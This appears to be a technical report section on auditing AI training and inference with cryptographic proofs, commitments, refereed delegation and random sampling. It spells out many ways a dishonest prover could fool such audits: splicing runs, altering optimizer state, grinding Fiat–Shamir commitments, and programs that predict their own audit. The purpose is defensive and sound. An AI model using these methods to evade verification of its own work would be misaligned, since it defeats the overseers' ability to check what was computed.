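The encoding is much larger than the computation it describes. For 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg's prover commits to 117 billion numbers and checks 108 billion entries against tables. Kilian's original construction has the same problem. Ball and Guan (*A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space*, 2026) note that it needs no cryptographic assumption beyond a collision-resistant hash function, but the prover has to store a PCP at least about as long as the computation's running time.

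For years this made full proofs impractical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives a typical overhead of a thousandfold or more, and cites zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, as taking about 15 minutes to prove one inference of a 13-billion-parameter model. The overhead has since dropped sharply. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how several groups had been reducing it over the previous two years.

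Solberg's system proves the 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, 50 times the 1.86 seconds it takes to run the model. Renting the chip for the proof costs 6.4 cents. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it presented in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve also hides the model's weights from the verifier. Its test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip, and an overhead of 72 times ordinary serving, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo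 de IA escribió* (2026).

| System | Parameters | Tokens | Chip | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (about 17 billion used per token) | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | no |
| Sable | 32 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | no |

Solberg compiled the figures for the other two systems from their documentation, and they don't all measure the same thing. FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together, and by default each of its proofs checks only one generated token. *Maverick* (2026), a rival approach with the same name as the test model, cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove a single token after a prompt of 1,024. Solberg's proofs cover every token of a reply, but about 20,000 proofs would reveal the model's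 weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems also require the provider to serve a whole-number version of the model, because the polynomials describe exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. Solberg's version picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3 percent higher. Because the arithmetic is exact, the proof needs no tolerance for rounding errors, and a prover can't hide small changes among them.

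Full proofs are much further from practical for training than for inference. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs of training, takes 130.6 seconds to check 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model, plus more than 20 minutes to commit to the weights. At that rate, checking each of a trillion training tokens once would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware, not counting the commitments.

Recomputing every segment of the $10 million run would also catch a single false step, and would cost the verifier about $10 million. If proofs of training had the 50-fold overhead that Solberg measured for inference, proving the run would cost the prover $500 million. A full proof makes sense when the verifier doesn't have the hardware to repeat the work or isn't allowed to see the weights, or when many people want to check the same result. FlashProve's proof takes 21 seconds to check on a single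 processor thread and is under 19 megabytes.

Song, like Lim and Yong earlier, reduces the computation needed by proving only a random sample of the committed work. The prover took 450 seconds for 153 samples on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. But sampling brings back the original weakness, because a proof of the sampled steps does not rule out a false step outside the sample.

### Two provers and a referee

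A verifier can also find a single false step with little work if a second prover has run the same computation honestly. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation. In the example of the switched weights, suppose prover A is honest and prover B tampered with segment 6,000. They start from the same initial weights but deliver different models, so the verifier, acting as referee, knows that at least one of them is wrong.

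The referee asks A and B for the hash of their state after segment 5,000. The hashes match, so the first disagreement comes later. The hashes after segment 7,500 differ, so the first disagreement lies between those two points. The referee then tries segment 6,250, where the hashes differ, and segment 5,625, where they match. Each round halves the stretch that contains the first disagreement. After at most 14 rounds, since log2 of 10,000 is about 13.3, the referee knows that A and B agree after segment 5,999 and disagree after segment 6,000. It loads the state they agree on, recomputes segment 6,000 and sees that B is wrong. The referee is certain to find the false step this way and recomputes only 0.01 percent of the run, while a random audit of the same size would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

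*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which both provers commit to their whole trace before the search starts, and the referee checks each answer against those commitments. Committing first is good practice, but the search doesn't depend on it as a random audit does. Even if B invents its answers during the search, A's answers are true, so any state they agree on is true. The search still ends at a step where they agree on a true starting state but disagree on the result. When the referee computes that step, it will get A's result. B could escape only by finding two states with the same hash.

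This requires at least a second full computation, as with the duplicated tasks of SETI@home. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism use an "optimistic" variant, in which one party posts a result with a deposit and others have a limited time to dispute it. The second computation then falls to whoever wants to check the result, but someone still has to do it, because only a party that knows the right answer can tell whether the posted one is wrong. That party also needs the same data and weights, which a company may not want to share.

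If both provers collude, they deliver the same false result and the referee has no disagreement to investigate. *Verde* (2025), a version of refereed delegation for machine learning, therefore calls for a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as they might if they rented from the same data center. The trainers would also need to be paid for the original computation and for taking part in disputes.

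Differences in rounding can also cause a dispute between two honest provers. If they use different chips, their results can differ in the very first segment, and the search would then stop there even though neither cheated. *Verde* avoids this with a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of all operations so that different chips produce identical bits. TAO, another system that Allen and colleagues describe, lets each chip compute in its usual way and settles a dispute by checking whether the result of a single operation lies within a tolerance that the parties committed to beforehand. Using a tolerance is harder over a long training run, where small differences can build up from one segment to the next until two honest runs no longer resemble each other. A random audit avoids this buildup by starting each check from the prover's own checkpoint.

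## What must the commitment scheme guarantee?

A random audit starts each check from a checkpoint that the prover supplies, so the prover must be able to supply only one checkpoint at each segment boundary. Suppose the prover trains honestly to the end of segment 6,000 and reaches state A, but wants to continue from state B, which it trained on forbidden data. If A and B have the same hash, the prover can open that hash as A when the verifier checks segment 6,000 and as B when the verifier checks segment 6,001. Both segments pass recomputation, and the hashes at the boundary match. The verifier could audit all 10,000 segments and find nothing wrong unless it compared the two checkpoints directly.

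### Binding

Binding is the property that rules this out. Cryptographers define it as a game for the prover:

```
1. Everyone agrees on the hash function H and the number of records N.
2. The prover outputs a root R, a position i, and two openings,
   one for record x and one for record x'.
3. The prover wins if x and x' differ and both openings
   check out against R at position i.
```

The scheme is binding if no prover with feasible computing power wins with more than negligible probability. The prover chooses R and doesn't have to build it from a real tree, so the definition covers provers who plan to cheat from the start.

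For a Merkle tree, anyone who wins this game has found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Suppose a prover wins at position 3 of the eight-segment tree. In both openings, the verifier's last step hashes two joined strings and gets R. If the joined strings differ between the openings, they are a collision. If they are the same, the openings agree on h1234, and we can compare the inputs to h1234 in the same way. The records at the bottom differ, so at some level different inputs must have given the same output. For 10,000 records, we compare at most 15 levels.

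A prover can search for collisions by brute force. After q hashes it has about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^-n if the hash has n bits. The first match is therefore expected after about 2^(n/2) hashes, far fewer than the 2^n possible outputs. For SHA-256 that is 2^128 hashes, which would take about 11 billion years at the roughly 10^21 hashes a second that the world's Bitcoin miners compute together. Murugesan and Du's drug-docking scheme uses 16-byte hashes, for which a collision would take about 2^64 hashes, or a fiftieth of a second at the same rate. The prover can also start its search long before the run, so an audit's time limit gives no protection.

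Mathematical weaknesses can make the search for a collision much faster. Finding one in SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit output, should have required 2^80 hashes, but researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google did it in 2017 with about 2^63. One weak function anywhere in a commitment can undermine it. Casas and Fidler (2024), in *TOPO*, describe a tool that lets astrophysicists commit to their analysis before they see the data. The tool combines the identifiers that Git, a version-control system, assigns to the code with a hash of the input files, then hashes the result with SHA-256. Git has long computed its identifiers with SHA-1 by default. If two versions of the code had the same identifier, the final SHA-256 hash would not distinguish them. Git checks for the known kind of SHA-1 attack, so exploiting this would be hard, but an audit protocol can avoid the problem by hashing the code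 itself with SHA-256.

### One record for each position

The game fixes a position i, and cryptographers call this form of the property "position binding". Without the position, an opening would show only that a record is somewhere in the tree. The prover could then compute a single segment honestly and open it for each of the 29 audited segments.

The verifier prevents this by using the segment's number to work out for itself which side each sibling hash goes on. Segment 3 is number 2 when counting from zero, or 010 in binary. Read from right to left, the digits place the segment's hash on the left of its sibling (0), the next hash on the right (1), and the last one on the left (0).

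The proof above also assumed that both openings have the same number of levels. If the verifier accepts openings of any length, the prover can pass off part of the tree as a record. The hashes h1 and h2, joined, form a 64-byte string whose hash is h12. The prover could present this string as the first record of a four-record tree, and the opening would lead to the same R without any collision. A verifier that expects a 16-gigabyte training record would notice, but a step of inference may produce only a few dozen numbers, so 64 bytes can look like a real record.

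Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, solves this by hashing records and inner nodes differently. The formulas are in the code documentation on docs.rs for Rekor, a log that uses the same kind of tree:

```
leaf       = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ record)
inner node = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)
```

The extra byte ensures that the hash inputs for a record and an inner node always differ. If their hashes matched, the two inputs would be a collision, so the proof again holds for openings of different lengths.

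Both parties must also fix N, the number of segments, before the run. A certificate log keeps growing, so each of its proofs includes the record's position and the size of the tree. In an audit of training, N follows from the agreed program. If the program specifies a million updates in segments of a hundred, N is 10,000. If the prover could announce N later, it could change which record counts as segment 4,127. It could also leave out a tenth of the run, and no selection from the remaining 9,000 segments would include the missing ones.

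Bitcoin had a bug of this kind. When a row of its tree has an odd number of hashes, Bitcoin pairs the last one with itself, so the lists a, b, c and a, b, c, c have the same root. Until developers fixed the problem in 2012, an attacker could repeat transactions in a valid block to make an invalid one with the same root, and cause computers on the network to reject the valid block too. A tree over 10,000 segments has 625 hashes in its fifth row, so with Bitcoin's rule it would have the same root as a list of 10,016 segments that repeats the last 16 at the end.

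### Hiding

Hiding is defined by a game. The verifier names two records, the prover commits to one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and the verifier tries to tell which. The commitment is hiding if no verifier with feasible computing power can do noticeably better than guessing.

A bare hash does not hide which of two records was committed, because the verifier can hash both and see which hash matches. A hash hides only data that nobody can guess, so Casas and Fidler's statement that a hash reveals no details about the data is true only in that case. Nobody will guess a secret 12-gigabyte checkpoint, but a language model picks each token from a list of perhaps 200,000. If a leaf contained only the chosen token, a graphics chip could find it by hashing the whole list in a fraction of a millisecond. A rival who suspects that a developer trained on a certain public dataset could hash that dataset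 and look for the result among the developer's leaves.

The remedy is a salt, a random string that the prover adds to the record before hashing:

```
leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ record)
```

With a secret 32-byte salt, someone who guesses the record correctly still can't confirm the guess without trying up to 2^256 salts. The prover reveals the salt when it opens the leaf. Each leaf needs its own salt because every opening also reveals a neighboring leaf's hash. When the prover opens segment 3, it must send h4, and if the two leaves shared a salt, the verifier could test guesses about segment 4. Storing the salts for 10,000 leaves takes 320 kilobytes. Alternatively, the prover can store one secret key and compute each salt by hashing the key with the segment number.

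Salts don't weaken binding, because a different salt is a different input to the hash. But salts must have a fixed length, or the prover could move the boundary between salt and record and open the same string as two different records. Salts also let the prover produce many roots for the same trace, which matters if the selection depends on the root.

The prover needs hiding to protect its secrets, but the audit is sound without it. The bound in the earlier derivation holds even if the prover sends the entire trace openly. Protocol Labs Research, in explaining commitments to lists, notes that secrecy of the entries isn't part of the definition. Soundness depends on hiding only if the verifier draws the selection in advance and commits to it, in which case the verifier's commitment must be hiding. If the verifier audits a single segment and sends the bare hash of that segment's number, the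 prover can hash all 10,000 numbers, find the right one and cheat on every other segment.

Salts protect only what the prover never opens. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* opens a few intermediate values in the clear, which reveals some information about the model. Opening a training segment reveals far more, because the segment contains every weight the model had at that point. A developer who wants to keep its weights secret therefore needs something besides a hiding commitment, such as a zero-knowledge proof of the segment or a computer that both sides trust to do the recomputation.

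### What to include

If the prover committed only to the trace, it could decide later what computation the trace records. The table lists what else the prover must commit to.

| Item | What the prover could do if it were missing |
|---|---|
| Program, including library versions and numerical precision | Look for a program that fits the opened records |
| Starting weights | Run a cheaper model and present it as the agreed one |
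| Inputs or training data | Use other data and name the permitted data later |
| Random seeds | Invent randomness that explains a false result |
| Data order | Arrange the batches to steer what the model learns |
| Links between segments | Splice together parts of different runs |
| Delivered result | Hand over a model from another run |

The prover can combine all of these in one short string:

```
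C = H( H(program) ‖ H(starting weights) ‖ H(data) ‖ H(seeds)
       ‖ H(data order) ‖ N ‖ R ‖ H(delivered model) )
```

The verifier also receives the parts, which total less than 250 bytes, and compares them with what the parties agreed. A prover who wants to keep an item secret can salt it. Adding a contract identifier stops the prover from submitting the same run to two customers.

Some items, such as the commitment to the model's weights, must be fixed long before the run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* separates the server's messages, which may be false, from a "ground truth" that contains the correct weights. For a large model, the client holds only a commitment to those weights. If the server could supply a new commitment with every answer, it could commit to a smaller model and correctly prove that it had run that one.

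Recomputing segments individually does not check the links between them. Suppose a prover trains model A as agreed and model B on forbidden data, and wants to deliver B. It commits to the first 9,999 segments of A's run, then starts segment 10,000 from B's weights and trains for a hundred updates on the permitted data. It delivers the result, a slightly changed B. Each segment is correct and the last one ends with the delivered model, so the verifier would find nothing wrong even if it recomputed all 10,000 segments from their opened starting states.

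Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol leaves this gap and note that hashes alone can close it. The prover sends the hashes of all 10,001 boundary states, 320 kilobytes in total, and the verifier checks that each segment's record uses the right two. This exposes the splice, because A's state after segment 9,999 and B's state before segment 10,000 have different hashes. To hide it, the prover has to commit to a false segment that starts from A's state and ends at B's, as in the earlier example of the switched weights. These checks therefore force the prover to replace a splice that no recomputation could reveal with a single false segment, which recomputation can reveal but a random audit will probably miss.

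A link must also cover the whole state. The records of Nguyen and colleagues contain a full checkpoint at the start of a segment, but only the weights at the end. If the verifier compares only weights, the prover can alter the optimizer's state at any boundary. Adam keeps a running average of recent updates and keeps moving the weights in that direction. A prover who replaces the average with its own numbers can move the weights almost anywhere in the next few updates, and the verifier will get exactly the same weights when it recomputes the segment. To prevent this, each segment must end with a complete checkpoint. In the billion-weight example, an opened segment then takes 24 gigabytes instead of 16.

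### Receipt, storage and refusal

The verifier must have the commitment before anyone selects what to audit, and must know who sent it. A file date on the prover's own computer doesn't prove when the commitment was made, because the prover can set it. The verifier can be convinced by receiving the commitment over a secure connection and noting the time. Convincing a court or another government takes more evidence, because the prover could deny having sent the commitment, or the verifier could fabricate one.

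Casas and Fidler handle this with a digital signature and a public timestamp. The scientist signs the hash of the analysis with a key publicly tied to their name, then posts the signed hash on a preprint server or a blockchain before analyzing the data. The signature also makes it riskier to prepare many analyses and publish only the most favorable one, because anyone can ask what became of the others. This works only if each scientist uses a single known key, since the hashes don't show how many analyses someone has registered under other names. A public record also prevents the prover from sending one root to one verifier and a different root to another.

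The prover benefits from a signed receipt too. Without one, a hostile verifier could claim that the root arrived late or that the prover sent a different one.

After committing, the prover has to keep the trace until it has answered every request. It can keep just a few checkpoints and recreate the rest on demand only if its training is reproducible to the bit, because a single rounding difference would change the hash. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, the example's 120 terabytes cost $2,400 a month, which is little compared with a $10 million run. Nguyen and colleagues put the storage for one of their small networks, with 300,000 parameters, at 2,312 megabytes if the prover keeps every checkpoint until the end. Committing and auditing one epoch at a time reduces the peak to 140 megabytes. But once the prover has deleted the unaudited checkpoints, no one can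 draw a second sample, so this method doesn't suit agreements under which an inspector may return years later.

The verifier has to treat a refusal to open as a failed check. If it drew a replacement whenever the prover reported a lost file, the prover could claim to have lost every false segment selected and be certain to pass. If a tenth of the segments are false and the verifier excuses one missing record out of 29, the prover's chance of passing rises from 4.7 percent to about 20 percent, and the verifier would have to audit 46 segments to bring it back below 5 percent. Disks do fail, so it makes more sense to require backup copies than to excuse missing records. The verifier also has to count it as a failed check when a prover says that a segment is too sensitive to show. The parties need to agree before the run on how the verifier may inspect sensitive records, because a prover who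 can claim secrecy after seeing the selection can use that claim to protect false segments.

### Records that must last for years

Cryptography that is secure today may be broken by the time someone opens an old record. This hardly matters in an ordinary audit, because the prover opens its records within days. But if two governments want to be able to check a 2026 training run in 2040, they have to consider hashes and signatures separately, because later discoveries would affect them differently.

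A collision attack discovered in 2035 doesn't endanger a root the verifier received in 2026. To use a collision, the prover must find both inputs together and build one of them into the tree before sending the root. Once the tree is fixed, the prover needs a second preimage, which is a different input with the same hash as a given one. For SHA-256, brute force would take about 2^256 attempts, or 2^242 if any of the tree's 20,000 hashes will do. A large quantum computer would still need around 2^128 steps for one given hash. Collisions have proved much easier to find than second preimages for MD5, a hash function from 1991. Researchers published its first collisions in 2004, and an ordinary laptop can now produce them within seconds. By 2024, nobody had published a practical way to find second preimages.

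This reasoning fails if the prover already knew of the attack in 2026 and kept it secret. That is a realistic worry for AI, because the companies that would be provers also own the models best at finding such attacks. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

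The statement doesn't name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported two days earlier that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also declined to name any, and had confirmed only that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms in use. Outsiders therefore can't be sure whether it affects hashes, signatures or neither, though there are some hints. Both companies recommend moving to the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency, NIST, which replace public-key encryption and signatures but leave SHA-256 in place. The same week, the National Security Agency asked operators of sensitive systems to list their public-key algorithms and digital signatures, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

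The statement also says that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from hash functions, including SHA-256, so a complete break of SHA-256 would presumably have affected it. But its designers made it secure even if someone finds collisions, which are what a prover needs to break binding. The evidence is therefore reassuring about SHA-256, but it doesn't rule out a collision attack.

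One precaution is to choose a hash function that cryptographers have studied for a long time. Danga (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that the researchers compared five candidates for a blockchain that has to stay secure for decades and recommended Keccak-256. They rejected the faster BLAKE3 because cryptographers have analyzed it less and it mixes its input in only seven rounds. A prover could also build two trees over the same records, one with SHA-256 and one with Keccak-256, and send both roots. It would then need collisions in both functions to open a position in two ways. This doubles the hashing, which is small compared with the computation for training.

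Signatures are more fragile, because if someone learns to forge a scheme's signatures in 2035, every earlier signature made with that scheme loses its value as evidence. The prover could then claim that its 2026 root is a forgery, and the verifier could forge a root to incriminate the prover. A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures that Casas and Fidler use. Newer schemes have been studied for less time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack affects no production systems. A hash-based signature such as SLH-DSA suits a commitment built from hashes, because it adds little to what the parties already assume. Its signatures take 8 to 50 kilobytes, which would burden a website but is negligible in an audit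 that transfers terabytes.

The parties can also renew a signature while its scheme is still secure. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA advises organizations to re-sign their software with new algorithms. To renew an old commitment, a timestamping service uses a newer scheme to sign the root, the original signature and the date. Someone who later forges a signature under the old scheme won't be able to produce a renewal from that time.

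Renewing a hash takes much more work. While the old function is still secure, the prover rereads the entire trace and builds a new tree with a new function. Each leaf of the new tree contains a record, its old salt and its old sibling hashes. Later openings must match both roots. The new root fixes the records and their old openings at a date when nobody could have forged them. A prover who has deleted the trace can't do this, so using two hash functions from the start is safer for long-lived records.

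The commitment must keep records secret for longer than it must bind the prover to them. Binding has to last until the prover opens its last record, but anyone who copied the root can keep testing guesses about its contents forever. A longer salt helps. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function and the salt has 64 bytes, twice the length of the hash, then for almost every possible record, about equally many salts produce a given leaf, so even unlimited computing power would reveal practically nothing about the record.

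### Binding and truth

A prover can fill 10,000 records with random bytes, build a valid tree over them, sign the root, and have it timestamped. This commitment is as binding as a commitment to an honest run. Casas and Fidler say that their method guarantees that a specific pipeline and dataset produced the results, but the hashes alone can't establish that, so someone has to rerun the code and compare the output.

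Recomputation can show that a segment follows from its recorded starting state, data and program, but it can't establish many other facts that matter to a verifier. If a developer commits to a dataset labeled "licensed news articles", the verifier can confirm years later that the bytes are the same, but must ask the publishers whether they granted a license. If the developer also ran a second training job and never committed to it, the records of the first job will show nothing wrong.

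## How must the audited steps be chosen?

The audited steps must be chosen at random, except for any that the parties agree to check every time, such as the first and the last. Nobody on the prover's side may predict or influence the random numbers. A prover who knows the selection rule knows which steps are safe to fake. In an early scheme for auditing training, the verifier recomputed the segments in which the weights had moved farthest, on the assumption that a forged record would contain unusually large jumps. As Zhao, Chen and colleagues recount in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), other researchers then designed false records that this rule missed.

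### Whom the parties have to trust

| Source of the random numbers | Who could help a dishonest prover | Who could aim the audit at the prover's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's private draw | The verifier | The verifier |
| Joint coin flip | Only both parties together | Nobody without the prover's help |
| Public beacon | The beacon's operators | The beacon's operators |
| Hash of the next block | Whoever produces the block | Whoever produces the block |
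| Verifiable random function | The key holder, by revealing the result early | Nobody, once the key and the input are fixed |

A verifier that draws the audited steps privately has to trust only its own computer. In the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, the prover posts a hash of the weights after each stage of training, and the verifier then uses a secret to draw the stages it will check. The random numbers that order the training data come from a different seed, made by hashing the latest block of a blockchain together with the prover's identity. The prover needs this seed to train, so the verifier can't use it for the audit. A private draw convinces only the verifier, because a customer or another government can't tell whether the verifier told the prover in advance which stages it would check.

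A beacon is a public service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. The US standards agency NIST runs one that issues a new number every minute, and the parties could agree to use the first number published after the root arrives. They would then have to trust the operator not to reveal it early. Kaltofen's *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics* proposes a similar service for AI systems that do large calculations. The prover sends each commitment to a cloud server and receives random bits in return, and time stamps let the verifier check that the commitment came before the bits.

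Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the hash of the next block on a ledger to choose the audited steps. On Bitcoin, a miner who finds a valid block knows its hash before publishing it, and can discard the block if the hash would expose the prover. This costs the miner the block's reward, currently 3.125 bitcoins plus fees, and another miner may find the block that replaces it. If a tenth of the segments are false and the audit covers 29, an allied miner with a quarter of the network's computing power could raise the prover's chance of passing from 4.7 to 6.2 percent. On a small ledger whose members take turns producing blocks, discarding one might cost nothing, and the prover could be a member.

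With a verifiable random function, the operator can prove only one output correct for each key and input, so it can't pick a result it likes. But it can compute the output before anyone else. In *VeriLLM*, the scheduler that distributes work among the machines holds the key. It must register the matching public key and pay a deposit before it assigns any work. If it could register a key later, it could try many keys until one gave a convenient result.

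The input used to select the steps also matters. When the scheduler assigns roles to the machines, the input is a hash of the user's request, the model stage and the number of available machines, so the scheduler knows the outcome as soon as the request arrives. If a protocol selected audited steps from an input like this, a dishonest scheduler could tell the prover, before it commits, which steps will be audited. Adding the prover's root to the input prevents that, but the scheduler and prover could then try different roots until they found a selection that suited them.

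Choosing steps at random does not ensure that the verifier recomputes them, whatever the source of randomness. Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail" and checking costs anything, no system of payments has a stable outcome in which both sides are always honest. If provers never cheat, a verifier saves money by approving everything without checking, and then provers can cheat again. They propose including harmless deviations in the training record and paying the verifier for each one it finds among the audited stages.

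### A coin flip by commitment

The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier. Nguyen and colleagues assume a verifier that follows the protocol, and leave a dishonest one to future work. In an audit between rivals, the verifier may care more about learning the prover's secrets than about the audit. Opening a training segment from near the end of the run would reveal an almost finished model. In the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, the committed records are a data center's timestamped traffic, and a verifier who chose freely could request the traffic from any hour that interested its intelligence service.

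Random selection makes such targeting much harder, because a sample of 29 segments out of 10,000 rarely includes any particular one. It protects less well against a verifier who wants any one of the last 100 segments, because the sample includes at least one of those 25 percent of the time.

To make sure that the selection really is random, the two parties can draw it together:

1. The prover picks a random 32-byte number a and sends H(a) together with its root.
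2. The verifier picks a random 32-byte number b and sends it.
3. The prover reveals a, and the verifier checks it against H(a).
4. Both compute a XOR b and derive the 29 segment numbers from the result.

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so 1011 XOR 0110 is 1101. If one number is random and independent of the other, the result is random too, however the other party chose its number. The commitment in the first move makes the two numbers independent. Without it, a prover who had seen b could work out which a leads to the selection it wants. The verifier can't adapt b to a either, because nobody can recover a, which is 32 random bytes, from its hash.

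Whoever reveals last learns the result first and can then abort. The prover gains nothing by aborting, because the audit already treats its refusal as a failed check. But a verifier who revealed last could blame a lost connection whenever the selection left out the steps it wanted to see, and ask for another flip. It is therefore better for the prover to reveal last.

Cankaya and colleagues use a version in which both sides commit before either reveals, but they use it to keep either side from smuggling out information. The device that monitors the data center's traffic has to fill certain fields of every network packet with random numbers, and a side that chose those numbers alone could hide information in them. The two sides prepare the numbers in bulk so the traffic doesn't have to wait.

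### Letting the commitment choose

All of these methods need someone other than the prover to act after the root arrives. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without this. They replaced the verifier's random message with a hash of everything the prover had sent so far. In the audit of the training run, the prover would compute

```
seed        = H(C)
selection j = H(seed ‖ j) mod 10,000      for j = 1, 2, 3, ...
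```

until it has 29 different segment numbers, counting the segments from zero. C is the string from the previous section that combines the root with the hashes of the program, the data and the other agreed items. The prover sends C and the 29 openings in a single message, and anyone can repeat the calculation, even years later. The seed has to depend on all of C. If it depended only on the root, the prover could learn the selection first and then look for a program or a dataset that fits the opened records.

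In Kaltofen's example, a prover states the determinant of an enormous matrix, and the verifier checks it only modulo a random prime p, which takes far less work. If the prover knew in advance that p would be 7, it could state 1,007 instead of the correct 1,000, because both leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. (Real protocols use much larger primes.) Kaltofen therefore computes p by hashing the matrix and the stated determinant. The protocol later derives another random number by hashing the matrix, the stated determinant, p, and the polynomials the prover has sent since.

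Murugesan and Du list removing the interaction between supervisor and participant as one improvement to the 2004 sampling scheme for grid computing. The participant instead hashes its Merkle root repeatedly, and each result gives the position of one sample, so it can finish without waiting for the supervisor to reply. But a participant who dislikes its sample can change the tree and get another, a weakness also described in the 2004 paper.

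### Grinding

A prover who has faked a fraction s of the steps passes with probability (1 − s)^k for each commitment it tries, so it needs an average of

```
1 / (1 − s)^k
```

tries. With a tenth of the steps false and 29 audited, that is about 21. After q tries, the probability that at least one has worked is at most q × (1 − s)^k.

Each try takes only a few dozen hashes. The prover doesn't have to redo any training, or even write a new false record. The leaf for a false segment can be any 32 random bytes, because the prover fails anyway if the audit selects that segment. For each try, the prover replaces those bytes, recomputes the 14 hashes between that leaf and the root, hashes the new C, and derives segment numbers until it reaches a false segment. An ordinary laptop would finish 21 tries in well under a millisecond.

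The prover can also use grinding to skip more of the work. A single graphics chip can finish 2^40 tries within an hour, and with that many tries the prover can expect to pass an audit of 29 segments even if more than 60 percent of the run is false.

The verifier can respond by auditing more steps:

| Share of steps that are false | k for 95%, selection drawn after the commitment | k for 95% against 2^64 tries | k at which the prover needs 2^128 tries on average |
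|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 69 | 128 |
| 10% | 29 | 450 | 843 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,712 | 8,828 |

Song's allowance of 2^64 tries is reasonable for a well-funded prover. At the combined hash rate of the world's Bitcoin miners, that many tries would take less than a second, while no one could make 2^128. For the training run, though, 843 segments are more than 8 percent of the computation, and opening them at 24 gigabytes each would transfer 20 terabytes instead of 0.7. Succinct proofs can use many more samples because each opened position is tiny, which is one reason Fiat–Shamir is common there.

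The 2004 paper proposed making each try expensive instead. If the hash that derives the samples is slow enough, the expected number of tries costs more than doing the work honestly. But honest participants and the supervisor must compute the slow hash too. In the $10 million training run, skipping a tenth of the work saves $1 million. With 29 audited segments, one derivation would have to cost about $47,000 to make 21 tries unprofitable. With 100 segments, the prover needs 38,000 tries, so $27 per derivation is enough, and with 200, a small fraction of a cent is enough. A slow hash therefore works well only with a larger sample. Even then, it does not deter a prover who is willing to pay for the tries to get a false result accepted.

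### Programs that predict their own audit

Some recent attacks on Fiat–Shamir succeed on the first try, no matter how many steps are sampled. The usual security proofs model the hash as a random function that can't be written down, but a real hash function is a short program, so a prover can include it in the computation it is supposed to be proving.

A toy version for the training run shows the idea. Suppose that the prover may write the training program and includes the following rule. Before each segment, the program considers a fake trace in which the weights never change from their starting values. It calculates the commitment to this trace and the 29 segments which that commitment would select. If the current segment is one of the 29, the program leaves the weights alone, and otherwise it trains normally. (It needs its own hash for this calculation, but programmers have long known how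 to write programs that reproduce their own text.)

The prover now commits to the fake trace without doing any training. The hash selects exactly the 29 segments in which the program leaves the weights unchanged, so every recomputation matches, although the other 9,971 segments are false.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used self-reference of this kind against a family of succinct proofs based on the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Whatever hash function the proof system uses, they could construct a computation for which it accepts a false result. Cryptographers had known of such failures since 2003, but only in protocols designed to fail. GKR-based systems are in practical use, as Fenzi notes in *How to prove more false statements* (2026).

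Fenzi extended the attack to proof systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora. These systems are vulnerable when a cheating prover can prepare an acceptable proof before it has fixed the statement. The paper also proves that if the first random number depends on the generated statement, and not just on the program that generates it, the system is as sound as it would be for an ordinary statement.

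Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) calls the situations where the 2025 attack works highly contrived, but states that the result makes general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir impossible. Researchers now limit their claims accordingly. For example, *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves its protocol sound when the verifier draws the random numbers, but makes no claim about the version that replaces them with hashes.

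Ordinary training code does not need to hash its own trace, so a verifier who writes or reads the program would probably notice the toy attack. But a regulator will often have to audit a program the developer wrote, which may be too long to read carefully. A random number from outside avoids this problem because no program written before the number exists can compute it.

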